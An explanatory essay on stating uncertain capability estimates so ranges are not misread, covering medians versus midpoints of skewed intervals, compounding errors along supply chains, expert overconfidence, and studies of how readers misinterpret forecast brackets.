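# Stating uncertain capability estimates so that a range is not misread

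## What does a range say, and what does it leave out?

A capability estimate is a judgement about what a rival, a weapon programme or an AI system can do, or what means it has to do it, such as how many missiles a country has built, how much uranium it has enriched, or how long a task an AI model can finish unaided. Intelligence services, defence ministries, research institutes and AI companies all make such estimates, nearly always on partial evidence, because rivals conceal their programmes, tests cover only some of the tasks that matter, and sources contradict each other. Analysts therefore often give a range or a limit when their readers would prefer a single number.

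Most readers of a range still need a single number. A budget has one figure per line, and comparing a rival's arsenal with one's own requires assuming some size for it. If the analyst leaves readers to choose that number themselves, they can choose the wrong one even when the estimate is correct.

Suppose an analyst writes that a rival state holds "25,000 to 400,000" advanced AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run AI models. A reader cannot tell from this sentence alone how sure the analyst is that the true number lies within the range, or which values in it are more likely. It isn't even clear that both ends refer to the same unknown number.

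### The basic terms

A point estimate is a single figure that an analyst gives for an unknown quantity. It is based on a probability distribution, written down or not, which assigns a likelihood to every possible value. The central value, the figure used to represent the middle of that distribution, can be the mode, the median or the mean. The mode is the most likely value. The median is the value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. The mean is the average of all the possible values, weighted by probability, so a small chance of a very large value pulls it upwards. If the analyst doesn't specify a central value, it is best to use the median.

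An interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the true value. A 90% interval usually leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below the lower bound and a 5% chance that it is above the upper bound. If "25,000 to 400,000" is an interval with equal tails, the chance that the rival has more than 400,000 chips is one in four for a 50% interval and one in 200 for a 99% interval. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, discourages giving any range without a probability because such a range "lacks a defined meaning".

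A one-sided bound gives only a ceiling ("at most 400,000") or only a floor ("at least 25,000"), so the central value could be almost anywhere on the permitted side. In their review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) class "up to x" with a bare "between x and y" because neither describes the underlying distribution. An upper bound also differs from a worst-case estimate, which is the most dangerous value the analyst thinks possible.

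Finally, a distribution can be skewed, meaning that its tail is longer on one side than on the other. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) applies one measure of skew to inflation forecasts, based on the quartiles, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the probability lie. The measure subtracts the distance between the lower quartile and the median from the distance between the median and the upper quartile, then divides the result by the distance between the quartiles. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive number means a longer tail towards high values.

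When a forecast has no skew, the choice of central value hardly matters. In the Bank of England's *Inflation Report fan charts* (2017), the mode, median and mean of forecast inflation for the end of 2018 are all 2.4%. By August 2024 the Bank's forecasters saw more risk on the upside, and their forecast for two years ahead had a mode of 1.7% and a mean of 2.0%. The Bank's target is 2%, so a reader who looked at the mean could conclude that inflation would be on target, while one who looked at the mode could conclude that it would be comfortably below. MNI, in *Skew in the forecasts the most surprising part of today's communication* (2024), guessed that the rate-setting committee had struggled to agree on the numbers.

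Wallis (1999) had already made this complaint in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*. He objected that the Bank's "central projection" was the mode, which understated average inflation, even though the Bank's own goal was set in terms of the average. He also pointed out that choosing the mode implies that all errors are equally bad, whatever their size. Someone who minds errors in proportion to their size should prefer the median. "Central" is therefore an incomplete description, and "best" is worse. Hart and colleagues advise against "best estimate" altogether and want the writer to specify which central estimate it is.

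### One unknown number, many cases, or several sources

Analysts use "X to Y" for at least three different things.

The chip estimate, as its author meant it, expresses uncertainty about one number. The rival has a definite number of chips on a given day, but the analyst doesn't know that number. Only one value in the range can be true, and better evidence would narrow the range.

Now suppose the analyst writes that the rival's data centres hold "5,000 to 60,000 chips each". This range describes real variation between sites. One holds about 5,000 chips and another about 60,000, and further spying won't bring those figures together. *Uncertainty and Variability*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of body weight. Weighing people instead of judging by eye gives a more exact average, but it doesn't make their weights any more alike. The top of such a range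 describes at least one real case, so a planner who has to deal with every site is right to plan for it. A reader who interprets the range for the total stock the same way will mistake 400,000 for an actual total, when it is only a possible one. Both kinds of range can occur together, since an analyst may be unsure how much the sites vary, and Hart and colleagues use a separate form of expression for that case.

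A third analyst, summarizing other people's work, writes that "estimates range from 60,000 to 300,000". Each end of this range is one source's central estimate, and the analyst has left out the interval around it. The true value may well lie outside the range, particularly if all the sources relied on the same flawed records.

Two household surveys of violent deaths in the Iraq war, which van der Bles and colleagues cite, show how misleading the middle of such a spread can be. One survey estimated 601,027 deaths, with a 95% interval of 426,369 to 793,663. The other estimated 151,000, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. The midpoint between the two estimates, about 376,000, lies outside both intervals, so a reader who splits the difference gets a figure that is improbable according to either survey. Asking why the surveys disagree would be more useful.

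Senior people do split the difference between estimates. In a 2011 documentary that the same review quotes, Barack Obama recalled that some intelligence officers had put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the compound at 30 or 40%, and others at 80 or 90%. He told the meeting that it was "basically 50–50", a figure neither group had given. This is one recollection after the event, and the quantity was itself a probability.

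### The chip stock in full

The first analyst's sentence would be complete if it also included that the range is a 90% interval with equal tails, the median is 100,000, and the distribution is lognormal.

The term "lognormal" refers to a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, equal distances represent equal additions, so 100,000 is as far from 200,000 as 200,000 is from 300,000. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 25,000 is as far from 100,000 as 100,000 is from 400,000, because each step multiplies by four. A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its probabilities form a symmetrical bell curve on the logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, the same curve is bunched up on the left and has a long tail on the right.

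A distribution with a longer tail on the high side suits quantities that cannot fall below zero and that analysts estimate by multiplying uncertain factors, such as the number of shipments, the chips in each and the share still working. If an analyst estimates 100,000 chips and may be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the true number could be 75,000 lower or 300,000 higher.

*Log-normal distribution*, from the documentation of the modelling package Analytica, gives the spread as the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, raised to the power 0.608. Here that is 4 to the power 0.608, or about 2.32, and its natural logarithm, σ, is about 0.84. The mode of a lognormal distribution is the median times e^(−σ²), which is about 49,000 here. The mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), or about 143,000. The midpoint of the interval, the plain average of its two ends, is 212,500.

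Five readers could each take a different figure away as "the estimate":

| What the reader takes | Number of chips | Chance that the true stock is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | about 49,000 | 80% |
| Median | 100,000 | 50% |
| Mean | about 143,000 | 34% |
| Midpoint of the interval | 212,500 | 19% |
| Top of the interval | 400,000 | 5% |

The largest of these is about eight times the smallest, though nobody in the table has misquoted the analyst. The first three are all legitimate central values, provided the reader knows which one is given. The midpoint is not, because it divides the interval into halves of equal length but very unequal probability. About 76% of the probability lies between 25,000 and 212,500, and only about 14% between 212,500 and 400,000. The skew looks modest on the quartile measure, at about 0.28, but the midpoint is still more than twice the median.

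A reader who knew that the distribution was lognormal could recover the median by taking the geometric mean of the range's two ends (the square root of their product), which here is exactly 100,000. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a manual for people who build simulations, recommends using the geometric mean to check published figures. If the reported value is near the geometric mean of the interval's ends and below the midpoint, a lognormal distribution may fit. The smaller Iraq estimate meets both conditions, with a reported value of 151,000 against a geometric mean of about 152,000 and a midpoint of 163,500.

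But a bare range doesn't show the shape of the distribution, and readers usually assume one without noticing. Estimation software can't compute anything until someone has chosen a distribution. *Input Types*, the manual for the online estimation tool Guesstimate, gives three possible meanings for "low to high". As a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve), the chip range has a median of 212,500 and about a 3% chance of a negative number of chips, which is impossible. As a uniform distribution, it has the same median, but the two ends become absolute limits and every value between them is equally likely. As a lognormal distribution, it has a median of 100,000. In Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, "to" between two numbers produces a lognormal distribution.

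Even the upper bound of an interval depends on a convention. The standard interval leaves equal probability in each tail, but *Progression to the mean* (2026) explains, for medical predictions, that an interval can also be built from the most probable values, which generally makes it as short as possible. For the chip stock, this method gives a 90% interval of roughly 8,000 to 297,000. Its upper bound is a quarter lower than that of the equal-tailed interval, although the evidence and the stated probability are the same.

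Analysts can also overlook the tail. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) found that people who entered forecasts on a logarithmic scale tended to produce distributions with a strong right skew once converted to ordinary numbers, whereas people who used an ordinary scale produced very little skew. Those using the logarithmic scale probably accepted the skew because the curves looked reasonable on the screen. A long upper tail may therefore result partly from the scale on which the expert entered the forecast.

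Stating the median has a practical advantage. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, cite experimental evidence that people judge the median of a highly skewed sample fairly accurately, while their estimates of the mean can drift towards the median. An expert's "average" may therefore be closer to the median, and the label will then mislead whoever uses it.

### Three ways to misread it

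The example contains three distinct mistakes, which call for different remedies.

1. The reader takes the top of the interval for the centre. With the chip stock this means 400,000 in place of 100,000, and a value with a 5% chance of being too low becomes the expected one.
2. The reader takes the midpoint of a skewed interval for the median. This gives 212,500. The habit is harmless with symmetrical estimates, which is perhaps why it survives.
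3. The reader takes a one-sided bound for an estimate. "At most 400,000" becomes "about 400,000", although the analyst's central value might be 40,000 or 350,000. Nothing else in the sentence would allow the reader to correct the error.

The claim that decision-makers habitually read an upper bound as the middle needs to be tested, though people who write about intelligence and risk often assert it. Hart and colleagues refer to a tendency to focus excessively on the upper or the lower bound, so even the direction of the error is uncertain. They ask for research that includes decision-makers, who may reach different conclusions depending on how experts communicate the uncertainty. Experiments on how ordinary readers picture a range may not apply to a minister, who may do better with help from a staff of analysts, or worse if they see only a one-line summary.

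An official's actions alone also don't show whether they misread the range. An official who prepares for 400,000 chips may have mistaken the top of the range for its centre, or may have understood the estimate and decided that being underprepared would be worse than overspending. To tell which, one would have to know what number the official thought most likely.

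## How do analysts turn partial evidence into an estimate and a range?

The estimate of 25,000 to 400,000 chips came with a probability and a median, but a real analyst has to work out both from incomplete evidence. They can count what they see and correct for what they miss, multiply factors along a supply chain, ask experts, or work out limits that the true value cannot cross. Many estimates mix these methods. Ranges produced in different ways can look identical but cover different errors and deserve different degrees of trust.

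### Counting and correcting

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began to estimate German war production from the markings on captured equipment. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, recall that secret sources and interrogations had produced so many contradictory reports that analysts could find support for any output figure at any factory, and relied on whatever seemed reasonable.

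Analysts can use serial numbers to estimate how many tanks an enemy has. Suppose a country numbers its tanks consecutively from 1, and its enemy captures k of them at random, the highest numbered M. There must be at least M tanks. The enemy has not seen M − k of the numbers below M. These are spread over k gaps, so the average gap is M/k − 1. The gap between M and the true total should be about as long as the others, so adding one average gap to M gives an estimate of M(1 + 1/k) − 1. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) describes this as the best linear unbiased estimator. "Unbiased" means that the errors average to zero over many samples.

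The consultancy Statistical Consultants Ltd illustrates the formula with ten numbers drawn at random from 1 to 255. The highest was 232, so the estimate is 254.2. A 90% interval with equal tails runs from 233 to about 311, because if there were 311 tanks, there would be about a 5% chance that ten captured at random all had numbers of 232 or lower. The interval is lopsided even though no one used judgement to set it, with the estimate 21 tanks above the bottom and 57 below the top.

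For June 1940 to September 1942, Statistical Consultants Ltd reports a serial-number estimate of 246 tanks a month, compared with 245 in German records and about 1,400 from conventional intelligence. The figures differ slightly in other accounts, but the conventional intelligence estimate is several times too high in all of them.

The formula requires consecutive serial numbers and a random sample, and the analysts in London had neither. German tank makers received bands of serial numbers and never put two models in the same block of 100, so each change of model could leave numbers unused. An analyst who overlooked those gaps would have counted tanks that nobody had built. With tyres, which the division studied first, the sample was not random. Almost 60% of the markings came from aircraft tyres, many from planes shot down over Britain, but aircraft tyres made up only 15% of production. An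 aircraft tyre was therefore about eight times as likely as a lorry tyre to be sampled, so the analysts separated the two groups before comparing manufacturers. They had too few tyres from four makers, which together accounted for about 20% of output, to use serial numbers, so they inferred round figures from each maker's share of the sample.

The interval from 233 to 311 accounts only for chance in which tanks the enemy captured, so none of these problems affects its width. Similarly, a bootstrap interval for an AI model's score, which comes from recalculating the score on random resamples of the test tasks, accounts only for chance in which tasks the testers chose.

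### Multiplying along a supply chain

The tyre analysts also estimated how much each factory could produce. Each mould left its number on the tyres it made, and these numbers showed how many moulds a manufacturer had for each size. British manufacturers knew how many tyres one mould could make in a day, so the analysts multiplied the two figures to get the factory's capacity.

An analyst can estimate the chip stock the same way. Suppose the medians are 200 shipments, 1,250 chips per shipment and 40% of chips still working, for a product of 100,000 working chips. Each factor has a 90% interval from half to double its median, follows a lognormal distribution, and is independent of the others.

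Multiplying the tops of the three input ranges makes the top of the final range too high. It gives 400 × 2,500 × 80%, or 800,000 chips, which is eight times the median. Each input has only a 5% chance of exceeding its top, and if their errors are independent, all three will rarely be that high at once.

On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, and the widths of independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Each of the three factors has an interval that extends ln 2, or 0.693, on either side of its median, so the interval for their product extends √3 × 0.693, or 1.20, on either side. Since e^1.20 is about 3.3, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 3.3 times the median, or roughly 30,000 to 332,000 chips. Multiplying the three upper bounds gives 800,000 chips, which the true stock would exceed only about once in 450 cases. The gap between this product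 and the correct upper bound widens with every factor. With five such factors, the upper bounds multiply to 32 times the median, which the true value would exceed about once in 8,500 cases, while the correct upper bound is 4.7 times the median.

Compounding can also push an estimate down. Experts asked for a "best guess" often give the mode, which for each of these factors is about 84% of the median. Multiplying the three modes gives about 59,000 chips, and there is a 77% chance that the true stock is larger.

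Few real models are simple enough to solve with a formula, so analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then reads the median and the 90% interval off the results. These results depend on what the analyst assumed about the factors. Here, for instance, the lognormal distribution allows about a 1.5% chance that more than 100% of the chips are working.

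The most important assumption is that the errors are independent. One informant may have supplied both the number of shipments and their size, and someone who exaggerates one may well exaggerate the other. The table shows what happens as the correlation between the errors, measured on the logarithmic scale, increases.

| Correlation between each pair of errors | 90% interval, as a multiple of the median | Chance of exceeding 8 times the median |
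|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.30 to 3.3 | 1 in 450 |
| 1/6 | 0.25 to 4.0 | 1 in 150 |
| 1/2 | 0.18 to 5.5 | 1 in 45 |
| 1 (one shared error) | 0.125 to 8.0 | 1 in 20 |

Multiplying the upper ends of the ranges is correct only when a single error drives all the factors. A correlation of just one sixth between the errors is enough to produce the range of 25,000 to 400,000. Errors can also offset each other. If the analyst calculated the chips per shipment by dividing a reliable total by an unreliable count of shipments, an overcount makes each shipment look smaller, and treating the errors as independent would make the final range too wide.

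### Asking experts

Without shipping records to calculate from, an analyst may have to rely on experts. In expert elicitation, each expert gives several quantiles of a distribution, such as the value they think the true figure has a 5% chance of falling below. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) describes a simple version, in which the expert names a lower and an upper quartile.

The method an analyst uses to combine several experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose one expert's 90% interval for the chip stock is 25,000 to 100,000, with a median of 50,000, and another's is 100,000 to 400,000, with a median of 200,000. The analyst could average the quantiles on the logarithmic scale, or average the probabilities by giving half the weight to each expert's whole distribution. Both methods give a median of 100,000, but the first gives a 90% interval of 50,000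 to 200,000 and the second gives about 29,000 to 343,000.

Averaging the quantiles gives an interval that is no wider, in proportion, than either expert's own, so it doesn't show their disagreement. That is reasonable if the experts differ because of random errors. If they hold rival theories of how the smuggling works, averaging the probabilities seems safer, since each expert sees only a 5% chance that the true number is on the other's side of 100,000, and at least one of them is probably badly wrong. Analysts can also give more weight to experts who did better on questions with known answers. In a Delphi study, the experts give private estimates, see or discuss the group's answers, and then revise their own.

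### Intervals that are too narrow

A person's 90% intervals are calibrated if about 90% of them contain the true value. The share that does is the hit rate. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (2013, dating from 1969), Alpert and Raiffa asked people for quartiles of unknown quantities. Half of the true values should have fallen between the lower and upper quartiles, but the hit rate was only about one third. They begged their subjects to move the outer limits of their estimates further apart ("Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!").

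Later studies have found much the same with wider intervals. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% intervals typically contain the truth about half the time. They compared information technology professionals with students, asking both groups about the IT industry and about the students' university. The experts' intervals had midpoints nearer the truth, which should have raised their hit rate, but the intervals were also narrower, so they contained the truth about as often as the non-experts' did.

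Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, looked for the cause. They asked people about quantities that vary, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. People's distributions were about as wide as the real ones. To be calibrated, they should have been wider, because people were also unsure where the real distribution lay. Participants knew they lacked this knowledge but didn't know how to allow for it. An analyst can make the same mistake by describing how much data centres differ and forgetting to add their own uncertainty about the average.

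The consequences for a capability estimate could be large. Suppose the interval of 25,000 to 400,000 chips came from someone whose "90%" intervals contain the true value only half the time. If the distribution is still lognormal and the median is right, an actual 90% interval would run from about 3,400 to 2.9 million chips. This calculation applies results from quiz questions to professional analysts, which may be unfair. Weather forecasters, for example, are quite well calibrated, but they can check their forecasts within days, while the analysts in London had to wait until the end of the war to see the German records. The median is also the same for both intervals. An interval that is too narrow is a reason to take the tail more seriously, but it doesn't make 400,000 the likely figure.

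### Is it overconfidence?

Psychologists disagree about what the low hit rates mean, because the rates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one comparison of 80% intervals from Soll and Klayman's *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), people who gave the whole interval at once had a hit rate of 39%, while people who gave the two ends as answers to separate questions had a hit rate of 57%. The paper also found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers. In Winman, Hansson and Juslin's *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely a given interval was to contain the truth instead of producing the interval themselves.

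The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author conclude that the evidence for overconfidence is weaker than it looks. In ordinary conversation, people give up some accuracy to say something useful. "Between 1 million and 1 billion" is certainly true of Britain's population, but it is too wide a range to be useful. So when a researcher asks for a 90% interval, people may offer an informative guess and pay little attention to the percentage. In one study they cite, participants produced ten 90% intervals and then estimated that only about six were right. In another, 99% intervals were about as wide as 75% intervals. We would not expect either result if people sincerely had the stated confidence in their intervals.

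A reader of their essay objected that someone who understands 90% intervals and is paid to be calibrated would still be making a mistake by answering like this. Mandelkern's co-author replied that few studies pay for calibration, and that it is hard to do so. A participant could give nine intervals from zero to infinity and one that is obviously wrong, and would be scored as perfectly calibrated because nine of the ten contained the true value.

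Hansson, Juslin and Winman argue instead, in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, that people recall a few similar cases and treat the spread of those cases as the spread of all of them. A small sample usually misses the extremes, so the interval they give is too narrow. The same small sample gives a fair idea of what proportion of cases fall inside a given interval, which would explain why people do better at judging intervals than at producing them.

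These accounts bear on whether the experts are irrational, but they don't justify labelling a range "90%" when the analyst got it by asking for an interval. Even the better method in the comparison had a hit rate of only 57% when it should have had 80%. Changing the question does seem to help. The blog post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and only then said how confident they were that the truth lay between the limits. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time. Soll and colleagues used another method, in which they divided the whole scale into bins and asked for a probability for each, so that the expert had to consider the tails explicitly.

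### A cyber-risk study with human and simulated experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines elicitation and simulation to estimate how much AI could add to the damage from cyberattacks. It models nine kinds of attack. In each model, the yearly damage is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The paper estimates this damage for attackers with no useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI that could complete every task in two hacking benchmarks, which no system could do at the time.

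Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave a best guess, then the lowest and highest plausible values, and then their confidence that the truth lay between those two values, which is the question order that had worked in the study of 80% intervals. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. The researchers fitted a distribution with each best guess as its mode, and bounded it so that no probability could exceed 100%. For each draw in the simulation, they picked one expert at random, with equal probability, and sampled every factor from that expert's estimates. This preserved some of the correlation between factors that independent sampling would lose, because an expert who was pessimistic about several factors stayed pessimistic throughout a draw.

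The human experts' distributions of total damage had heavier tails as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues subtracted the median from each distribution and divided by the distance between its quartiles, so the heavier tails aren't just a result of larger damage estimates. The distributions were so skewed that the mean was above the upper quartile. If an official asked these experts for the average damage, they would give a figure that, by their own estimates, the actual damage had less than a one in four chance of exceeding.

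The researchers also asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. On average, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. Their uncertainty followed no clear pattern as the AI in the scenario improved. It was similar at all three levels of AI capability, and smallest for the AI available at the time, even though the situation without AI had the most data.

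Uncertainty should grow when experts judge something nobody has seen, and the human experts' tails did reflect this. Nobody knows the true damage, so we can't tell whether those tails were heavy enough, but the work of Soll and colleagues suggests they were still too light. The evidence is also limited. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, they judged a single scenario, and the comparison used one AI model that others have since surpassed. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Simulated experts still supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios because they are far cheaper, and anyone who uses them in the same way should check the upper tail separately.

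### Ceilings and floors

Sometimes an analyst can't say which values are likely but can show that some are impossible. CIA's *Eastern Front Turning Point* describes an American study that compared the supplies needed by the German armies that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with what transport could carry to the front. Such a comparison can set an upper limit. If roads and railways can deliver 15,000 tonnes a day and a division in combat uses 300, then no more than 50 divisions can keep fighting, whatever the enemy plans.

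Observed performance gives analysts a lower bound for the estimate. A missile that has flown 1,000 kilometres can fly at least that far with the same load, and may be able to fly further.

An analyst might use the method to estimate the rival's chip stock as follows. The rival's data centres have 560 megawatts of power, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including its cooling, so they can run at most 400,000 chips. The rival has also trained an AI model that would have required 25,000 chips working at once, so it has at least that many. The analyst writes "25,000 to 400,000".

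This range has the same ends as the earlier one but a different meaning. It has no median, and nothing in the evidence makes 100,000 more likely than 300,000. If the premises hold, there is no chance of a value outside the range, whereas the earlier interval left a 10% chance. The ends also refer to slightly different quantities, because the power supply limits how many chips the rival can run, and the rival could have more in storage. The premises may also be false, for instance if the rival rented the 25,000 chips abroad.

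Ceilings also tend to be well above the true value. To be safe, an analyst assumes that all the power goes to AI, that cooling is unusually efficient and that no equipment is idle. Each assumption is defensible, but combining them multiplies the top ends of several ranges, as before. A ceiling is often most useful as a check on another method. If 30% of a simulation's results exceed what the power supply allows, at least one of its factors is probably too high.

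### What to record with the range

A reader can interpret a range only if the analyst records the quantity, the date, the stated probability, the method, and what evidence would change the answer. For the chip stock, that could be:

> Our median estimate is that the rival owned 100,000 working advanced chips on 1 September. The 90% interval is 25,000 to 400,000, with a 5% chance that the true number is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. We multiplied the number of shipments by the chips per shipment and the share still working, and assumed a correlation of one sixth between the errors in these figures because one informant supplied two of them. Customs records confirming 200 shipments would narrow the interval to about 36,000 to 281,000.

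The words "working" and "owned" keep readers from confusing the estimate with a count of chips delivered or chips in use. The date matters because a stock can grow quickly. If the rival's stock doubles every year, an estimate that was right six months ago is now nearly 30% too low. The method shows which errors the interval includes and, in this case, that much of the interval rests on one informant. An analyst who got the interval from experts should also say how they asked for it and whether they widened it afterwards. Otherwise, a second analyst who knows that experts tend to be overconfident might widen it again.

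## How do readers picture the values inside a numerical range?

A full record of the chip estimate includes a median and a stated probability, but a summary may keep only "25,000 to 400,000". Readers then have to guess how likely the values in between are. Psychologists have studied these guesses mainly for rainfall, temperatures and floods, and mainly among students or people recruited online.

### Flat, bell-shaped or peaked

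Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how people picture the distribution of values within a range, and found that this varies a great deal from person to person. People who were better at working with numbers were more likely to picture something close to a bell curve, as were people who saw a best estimate next to the range. Simple graphs made people's perceptions more alike. It seemed to make no difference whether the range was for an outcome or a probability.

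Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, measured the shapes in more detail. They gave 200 psychology students the average yearly rainfall of four invented towns, each with an interval. One town averaged 30 inches, with a 95% chance that any year's total would be between 18 and 42. The students then had less than 20 seconds to estimate the chance that next year's total would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The stated probability differed between towns, but all four intervals implied nearly the same bell curve, so the right answers were always about 38%, 68% and 86%.

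The researchers dropped six students whose answers were incomplete or incoherent. They checked which of three shapes best fitted each remaining student's answers: a bell curve, a curve with a sharper peak and heavier tails, or a flat distribution in which every value is equally likely.

| Interval shown to the student | Bell curve | Sharper peak | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, average ± 5 inches | 79 | 83 | 32 |
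| 75%, average ± 7 inches | 78 | 68 | 48 |
| 90%, average ± 10 inches | 54 | 55 | 85 |
| 95%, average ± 12 inches | 38 | 62 | 94 |

A flat distribution fitted about one student in six with the 60% interval and almost half with the 95% interval. With the 95% interval, these students put the chance of landing within 6 inches of the average at about 48%, which was 20 points too low. Their distributions were 24.4 inches wide on average and the interval was 24 inches wide, so they treated the ends of the interval as roughly the limits of what could happen. Students misjudged the likelihood of values near the middle most with the 90% and 95% intervals, which are the ones analysts conventionally use.

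Students who did well on a ten-question maths test were more accurate overall but more likely to picture a flat distribution. With the 95% interval, a flat shape fitted 52% of the highest-scoring group and 35% of the lowest. When shown 90% or 95% intervals, the strongest students underestimated by an average of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for everyone else. This may be partly because the weaker students erred in both directions, so some of their errors cancelled out.

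These classifications are rough because each curve was based on only three answers, and often two shapes fitted almost equally well. Other researchers have reached different results. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), a review that focuses on weather forecasts, cites work by Tak and colleagues in which most people inferred a roughly normal distribution and less numerate people inferred a flatter one.

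People may picture a peak inside a range even after being told that every value is equally likely. In *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020), participants bid in an auction against a computer that chose its bid at random from a given range. They knew that every bid in the range was equally likely, and the researchers paid them according to how well they described the computer's likely bids. Most still reported a distribution with a peak inside the range. The result held in all seven versions of the experiment.

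Whether readers picture a range as flat or bell-shaped affects their view of the tails more than their view of the centre. Readers with either picture put the median at the midpoint, which is right for the rainfall but too high for the chip stock. The analyst's lognormal distribution gives about a 10% chance of more than 300,000 chips, while a bell curve with the same 90% interval gives 22%, and a flat distribution with 5% of its probability beyond each end of the range gives 29%. Both kinds of reader therefore think a very large stock is two or three times as likely as the analyst does, even though neither has mistaken 400,000 for the expected figure.

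### Motives

Readers may also picture the values in a bare range according to what they would like to be true. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found in two studies that people's motivations and worldviews affected the distribution they perceived behind an ambiguous range. Differences in numeracy or in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, did not explain the effect. The effect weakened but did not disappear when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

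If the same happens with capability estimates, an official who wants a larger budget may picture most of the probability near 400,000, while one who thinks the threat is exaggerated may picture it near 25,000. Both could quote the same sentence from the same analyst. The average error across a ministry would then depend on who worked there, and better mathematical training probably wouldn't remove the effect of readers' motives.

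### The temperature bracket

The clearest case of readers mistaking an upper bound for the central value comes from weather forecasts. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) gave people forecasts of the daytime high and the night-time low, each with an 80% interval. Some participants saw the interval as a bracket, with the upper bound at the top, the single best forecast in the middle and the lower bound at the bottom. A prominent key explained each number in plain language.

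When asked for the most likely temperatures, 36% of participants gave the number at the top of the bracket as the daytime high and the number at the bottom as the night-time low. They thought the bracket showed how the temperature would change between day and night, and didn't realise that it expressed uncertainty. Savelli and Joslyn, who also wrote the 2021 review, call it a deterministic construal error when someone mistakes a display of uncertainty for a firm statement about some other quantity.

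The two researchers first assumed that they had drawn the bracket badly, and the review describes their attempts to fix it. They replaced the solid lines with broken ones, and then the bracket with a bar that had blurred, transparent ends, both of which design experts recommend for showing uncertainty. They turned the bracket round so that people would read the best forecast first, and moved the key inside the forecast, where it was hard to ignore. They also added a separate line joining the daytime high to the night-time low, so that nobody would need the bracket for that information. People kept making the error, at about the same rate in most of these versions.

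Another version showed only the best forecast with a plus/minus sign and the size of the likely error. Some participants still misread it, even though doing so meant adding the error to the forecast to get a "high" and subtracting it to get a "low".

Finally, the researchers gave the same information in words, without a graphic, and 94% of participants identified the intended high and low. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, found the error again among a broader group of users, and it again disappeared without the graphics. Numeracy and working memory explained only part of the error. Joslyn took part in all of these experiments, so a replication by an unconnected group would be useful.

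It isn't obvious why text worked. Savelli and Joslyn suggest that a picture makes a forecast look more concrete and therefore more certain, or that people think they recognise the picture and don't read the key. But the plus/minus version was hardly a picture, and people misread it anyway. Savelli and Joslyn also suggest that a single outcome is easier to think about than several possible ones, so people interpret the forecast that way before they notice another interpretation. Familiarity probably matters too, since weather websites usually print a high and a low together and participants expected to see them.

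Despite the misreading, people who saw the intervals were better at recognising unreliable forecasts than people who saw only a single temperature, and were more decisive about precautions. They also expected a narrower range of temperatures. People who get a single number imagine a spread around it, and in these experiments that spread was wider than the real one. The misreading affected some participants' decisions about heat and freeze warnings, although those who saw the bracket and those who read the text made equally good decisions overall.

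### Professionals make a related mistake

Even experienced forecasters can make the deterministic construal error. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes a study in which Wilson and colleagues showed professional weather forecasters a coloured chart of the probability that more than 0.01 inches of rain would fall. A third of them thought a stronger colour meant more rain, when it meant a higher chance of exceeding that amount. They would therefore mistake an almost certain drizzle for a downpour.

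In a study by Gerst and colleagues, specialists in emergency management, farming, water and energy looked at maps of the temperature outlook. Grey showed the probability of near-normal temperatures, but almost half thought it meant that temperatures would be normal. On an earlier set of rainfall maps, a deeper colour meant a higher probability of unusually wet or dry conditions, but most emergency managers and water experts read it as a forecast of extremely high rainfall.

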